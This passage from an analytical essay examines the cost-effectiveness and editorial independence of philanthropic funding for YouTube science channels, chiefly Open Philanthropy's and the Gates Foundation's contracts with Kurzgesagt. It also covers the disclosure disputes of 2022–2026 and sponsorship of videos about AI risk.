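Rational Animations shows how expensive it can be to build an audience with high-quality animation. It had the most views of the channels Abramovitch and Chen scored but ranked eighth per dollar, because it had spent more than all the others combined. "The Last Human" matched its views per dollar even with the cost of an entire contract counted against that one video, so commissioning Kurzgesagt was probably the cheaper way to get views. But Rational Animations regularly covers the topics Open Philanthropy wants to promote, so its subscribers will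 see more videos about them, while a Kurzgesagt subscriber's next video might be about black holes.

AI in Context is a better argument for building a new channel. Its makers expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for their first video, which had 8.9 million by December 2025. People watched it for 1.4 million hours, compared with an estimated 935,000 for "The Last Human", because it is nearly three times as long. But the channel's second video got less than a third as many views as the first. 80,000 Hours had also promoted the first video to the 500,000 people on its newsletter list, which is help that most new channels lack. Comparing successful new channels with Kurzgesagt also leaves out the new channels that never found an audience.

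Messinger acknowledges that the team doesn't know who is watching or whether the videos change what people do. She estimates that an hour of viewing is worth between a third and a three-hundredth as much as an hour spent reading the charity's website. Even at the low end, she thinks the videos are competitive with the charity's other programmes. 80,000 Hours was confident enough to double the video team's core staff, according to its *Half-year update* (2026).

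Each of the first two videos took around 450 hours of staff time. Zabel's team prioritized saving staff time, so hiring an outside studio was probably more appealing than the table shows.

80,000 Hours had also paid to reach other people's audiences. It named Kurzgesagt in *Which YouTube channels do you watch* as one of the channels it had partnered with to promote its work. Over two and a half years, the charity spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and YouTube sponsorships (80,000 Hours, 2025). The results generally met or exceeded its expectations, but a 2025 analysis suggested that the adverts were not attracting especially promising people as cheaply as it wanted. It cut both kinds of spending and put more into its own videos. This is some evidence against paying to reach a general audience, though a short promotion is a much weaker test than a whole video on the subject.

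Robert Miles's experience suggests a cheaper way to use an established channel, which is to appear in its videos. He has often appeared on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing, and estimated that people had watched those videos for about 97 million minutes, roughly twice the total for his own channel. A commenter on *Why I'm posting AI Safety related clips on TikTok* thought such appearances were a good way to find people who might work on AI safety, because the audience is already suited to it. Kurzgesagt's audience is far larger, but probably only a small part of it is as well suited to the careers Open Philanthropy hoped to encourage.

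## The dispute over disclosure and independence, 2022 to 2026

Outside the effective altruism movement, the argument was mostly about whether the money had compromised the studio. In December 2022 the YouTuber The Hated One released a video accusing Kurzgesagt of making propaganda for its billionaire sponsors. The studio replied with a written statement in January 2023 and a video in March.

### The accusation

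The Hated One estimated that Kurzgesagt had received $7 million from billionaires' funds. Supporters on Patreon, a site where fans pay creators directly, had given an estimated $3.5 million over the channel's history. In *How Kurzgesagt Cooks #Propaganda For Billionaires*, social media user saiv46 repeated these figures and added that billionaires had turned a five-person design studio into a media company with dozens of staff.

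Bill Gates was the video's main target. Most of the articles in the first half of its source list cover the Gates Foundation's record or subjects Gates has backed, such as tropical diseases and new climate technology. Only two of the roughly forty sources concern Open Philanthropy, and none of the articles is about longtermism or existential risk.

Yet most of the estimated $7 million came from Open Philanthropy. Its pages list two contracts, from December 2021 and March 2022, worth $5.6 million to $5.8 million at conversion, or about four-fifths of the total. The list also includes a Gates grant of $570,000, which leaves roughly $600,000 to $800,000 unexplained. The accusation therefore cited a large sum that came mostly from Open Philanthropy while criticizing the views of another funder.

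The Gates Foundation awarded its 49-month grant in November 2015 to "advocate and communicate" for increased and effective funding of global health research. That is a position on public spending, whereas Open Philanthropy described its contracts only by topic. Kurzgesagt may well have already held this position, but viewers would probably want to know that a funder was paying for advocacy.

The claim that billionaires built the studio is weaker. In Sublearn's transcript of *How We Make Money on YouTube with 20M Subs*, Kurzgesagt says the channel began to break even in 2015, after Patreon launched, sponsorships started and views increased. It then set up a company and hired its first full-time staff. The Gates grant came in the same year, so the timing fits the accusation, but the grant averaged only about $140,000 a year. The channel already had over 17 million subscribers when Open Philanthropy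 awarded its first contract.

### The studio's income

In its January 2023 statement, Kurzgesagt said that 65% of its income from 2020 to 2022 came from viewers, through its shop, Patreon and YouTube advertising. Commercial and institutional sponsorships and grants made up 24%. It said the Open Philanthropy money was for translations and TikTok videos, and that every deal it had signed ruled out editorial influence.

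The studio gave a longer account in a ten-minute video on 28 March 2023, the date listed by TheTVDB. The summary in Video Highlight's *How We Make Money on YouTube with 20M Subs* includes these shares of revenue over the previous eight years:

| Source of income | Share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Shop | 40% |
| YouTube advertising | 13% |
| Patreon | 9% |
| Open Philanthropy | 5% |
| Gates organisations | 3% |
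| Other institutions, such as the Red Cross and the UN | 2% |
| Remainder | 28% |

The remainder presumably includes commercial sponsorships and the work the studio did for clients, which was its main income in the early years.

Both sides chose comparisons that favored their own case. The Hated One compared the billionaires' money with Patreon income alone, leaving out the shop, which brought in more than four times as much. Kurzgesagt counted advertising revenue as money from viewers, although it comes from advertisers. If advertising is not counted as viewers' money, viewers supplied 49% of revenue over the eight years. That is a lot of independent income, but too little to call the studio almost entirely viewer-funded.

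The Hated One's estimates are also hard to reconcile with these shares. If Patreon's 9% was worth $3.5 million, total revenue was about $39 million, and the 8% from Open Philanthropy and Gates organisations was about $3.1 million, less than half of the alleged $7 million. Timing may explain part of the gap. The Hated One seems to have counted both Open Philanthropy contracts in full, although the first still had about a year left, and Kurzgesagt may have counted only the money it had received. The Patreon estimate could also be too low.

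On the same assumption, 3% from Gates organisations would be about $1.2 million, or twice the 2015 grant, so they probably paid for other work as well.

Kurzgesagt's eight-year average understates Open Philanthropy's share of its revenue once the funding began. Open Philanthropy awarded its first contract in December 2021, so nearly all of its 5% must have arrived in little more than a year. If Kurzgesagt had earned the same amount every year, that would be 40% of one year's revenue. Kurzgesagt was growing, so the true share was lower. If 2022 brought in a quarter of the eight-year total, for example, Open Philanthropy supplied about 20% of that year's revenue. The average also leaves out the €1.6 million contract of May 2023, which came two months after the video.

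A large share in one year doesn't necessarily mean the studio depended on the funder. If the money paid for extra work, Kurzgesagt could have lost the contract and still made its usual videos. The studio made roughly this argument in March, when it said the Open Philanthropy money went only to specific projects, such as new channels in other languages.

That description was incomplete. On its page for the first contract, Open Philanthropy listed creating videos on effective altruism and the long-run future first, and described translation as an additional use. Kurzgesagt's staff had reviewed the page, so the studio knew how its funder described the work. The March statement is literally compatible with the contract, since videos are specific projects too. But someone who heard only the studio's replies would probably conclude that Open Philanthropy paid to spread existing science videos,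 when it also paid for new ones on subjects it wanted to promote. According to Open Philanthropy, the May 2023 contract was only for new videos of this kind.

### Who chooses the topics

Kurzgesagt's main defence is that sponsors don't control what it says. According to Video Highlight's summary, the studio says its contracts let a sponsor suggest a broad area, such as global health or climate change, but bar any influence on details or conclusions. The agreements with Open Philanthropy are not public, so outsiders can't check their terms.

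Even if the clause is exactly as Kurzgesagt describes it, a funder can still affect what the audience learns. Each video takes the studio a lot of work, so one on the far future uses time that could have gone to another subject. The channel could give viewers a skewed idea of which problems matter most even if every claim in its videos were true. "Humanity's long-run future" is also less neutral than "global health", because treating it as a priority is already much of what longtermists argue for.

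The studio's best answer is that it would have wanted to cover these subjects anyway. It says it often suggested the topics of the Gates-funded videos itself. On its page about "The Last Human", Kurzgesagt attributes the sponsorship to a shared interest in humanity's far future, which fits the studio's long-standing optimism about what humanity could become.

One of the channel's critics provides some support for this. On 23 December 2021, Mell-Taylor (2021) accused the channel of a political slant in *The Inescapable Neoliberal Bias Behind 'Kurzgesagt — In a Nutshell'*. The essay appeared in the month of the first contract and six months before "The Last Human". Open Philanthropy's money can hardly have caused a bias that a critic had already found in the earlier videos, though it could still have strengthened one. The essay also can't rule out influence from the Gates Foundation, which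 had been paying the studio since 2015.

The answer is also awkward for the funder. If Kurzgesagt would have made the same videos without the contracts, the money didn't distort its choices, but it also achieved little. If the contracts led to more videos on the long-run future, they did what Open Philanthropy wanted, but they also changed what the channel covered. Kurzgesagt may have been completely sincere in both cases, because a funder can affect public debate by finding people who already agree with it and paying them to say more.

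The content of the videos is some evidence of independence. "The Last Human" doesn't mention AI or engineered viruses, the main concerns of Open Philanthropy's programme. A sponsor with control over the script would probably have asked for at least a sentence on them. The 2023 video on engineered viruses fits the programme much better, but that could be because the studio and the funder agreed about the danger.

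Open Philanthropy awarded three contracts in about a year and a half, and even without an editorial clause, a studio hoping for another would also have had a reason not to criticise longtermism. There is no evidence that Kurzgesagt held back for this reason, but the videos with an Open Philanthropy credit contain little criticism of the funder's ideas.

How much this matters depends on what viewers expect from the channel. In *Everybody Who Isn't "Viewers Like You"*, the physics blogger 4gravitons (2026) distinguishes educators, who explain what others have found, from people whose audience wants their independent judgement. American public television has long relied on foundations, government agencies and companies that want children to learn about particular subjects. 4gravitons considers such funding normal for educators on YouTube too, but a problem for anyone whose audience wants independent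 judgement.

Kurzgesagt both educates viewers and makes moral judgements. Explaining how smallpox overwhelms the immune system is education, and a grant for it is hardly more troubling than a foundation's support for a children's science programme. The funding deserves more attention when Kurzgesagt makes a moral judgement, such as telling viewers that the unborn are the largest disenfranchised group.

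### What viewers could find out

Kurzgesagt disclosed Open Philanthropy's support. The studio named the funder in "The Last Human" and stated on its website that the video "was sponsored by Open Philanthropy". It also lists the funder among past partners on its page for prospective sponsors. The Hated One took the contract sums from pages Open Philanthropy had published.

"Sponsored" is clearer than "partnered", since a partner might contribute only expertise. Kurzgesagt tells prospective clients that they can become a "credited sponsor" by covering a video's production costs. If "sponsored" meant the same thing for "The Last Human", Open Philanthropy paid for the whole video.

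People who only watched the video could easily have missed this. The narrator mentioned Open Philanthropy in connection with the new language channels, which suggests it was paying for translations. The credit on the website is more direct, but it gives no sum and doesn't mention that the funder's programme aimed to draw people into work on existential risks.

The link to 80,000 Hours had the same purpose. Open Philanthropy was also a major funder of that charity, so it was paying for both the video and the careers advice it linked to. This connection is the most important omission from the credit on the studio's website, because a viewer could reasonably have taken the link for an independent recommendation.

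It is unclear whether every translation and short clip carried a credit. "The Last Human" announced the new channels to English-speaking viewers, but someone who found a Hindi video a year later would probably not have seen the announcement. According to Open Philanthropy, only some of the short clips were to cover the funder's topics, so a general statement that it supported the studio's TikTok videos wouldn't identify those clips.

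YouTube's disclosure rules are fairly undemanding. Creators must tick a "paid promotion" box when a video includes a sponsorship, according to Google's *Add paid product placements, sponsorships & endorsements*. YouTube then shows viewers a short notice. Google's *Watching videos with branded content, sponsorships & endorsements* defines sponsorships to include any video that a company has financed wholly or partly, and notes that such videos generally promote the company's "brand, message, or product". Open Philanthropy had a message to promote, though no product, so on a plain reading "The Last Human" needed the label. A translated video about black holes is a harder case, because Open Philanthropy may have paid for the translation without promoting anything in it.

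The label shows that someone paid, but viewers need a credit to learn who. Google leaves further duties to local law, and in *Add branded content restrictions & disclosure labels* it refers creators in Germany to the state media authorities. Germany's Interstate Media Treaty requires broadcasters to identify a sponsor clearly at the beginning or end of a sponsored programme, and forbids sponsors to influence the content in a way that impairs editorial independence. These rules extend to online video that resembles broadcasting, which can include YouTube channels. If they applied to "The Last Human", the studio would have had to identify the sponsor clearly in the video itself, and a credit on a separate website would not have been enough.

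Kurzgesagt's fullest explanation of its funding, a March 2023 video, had about 5.4 million views in Sublearn's copy of the page, well under half the total for "The Last Human". Explaining the funding doesn't satisfy every viewer, however. One person who replied to saiv46 had loved the channel until videos with a Gates credit began to appear. The commenter didn't think the credit made the videos wrong, but could no longer fully trust them.

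### The 2025 Gates grant and videos about AI risk

The Gates Foundation gave Kurzgesagt another grant in 2025. On its page for prospective partners, Kurzgesagt calls the grant "generous" and says it supports the studio's mission of making free and independently produced videos for the public, but does not state the amount.

This purpose is much broader than that of the 2015 grant. Broad support gives the studio more freedom to choose its subjects, but it is harder to disclose because no single video is the obvious place for a credit. For example, it is unclear how Kurzgesagt's polio clip was funded, and the Gates Foundation has spent heavily on eradicating the disease.

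Kurzgesagt also came up in a newer argument about who pays for videos on the dangers of AI. In late 2025, a software professional criticised Kurzgesagt, the popular science channel SciShow and the science YouTuber Kyle Hill in a video titled *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*. The critic considers predictions of human extinction unsupported and thinks they distract people from disinformation, unemployment and human rights abuses. According to the video's description, the campaign group ControlAI sponsored "some of these videos".

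That phrase shouldn't be taken to mean that ControlAI paid Kurzgesagt. Brilliant sponsored the Kurzgesagt video on the critic's list, "A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?", and nothing connects the video to ControlAI's money, whether or not the critic is right about its content.

ControlAI paid for an episode of SciShow. It had 1.8 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 in total. Other groups have supported creators on a larger scale. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 projects through a programme it launched in 2025. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley required creators to devote 60% of their output over eight weeks to AI's effects on society.

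That requirement is stricter than the topic suggestions Kurzgesagt says it accepts. Like those suggestions, it leaves the conclusions open, and a fellow could meet it with videos about jobs. The ControlAI payment raises a more serious question about independence than Open Philanthropy's contracts did, because ControlAI campaigns for specific AI policies.

Hank Green, who runs SciShow, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he wants his viewers to hear a range of opinions on AI, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with people who disagree about it. He also leaned towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill us. The sponsor evidently hadn't bought his opinion, though most people who watched the sponsored episode probably never saw these comments.
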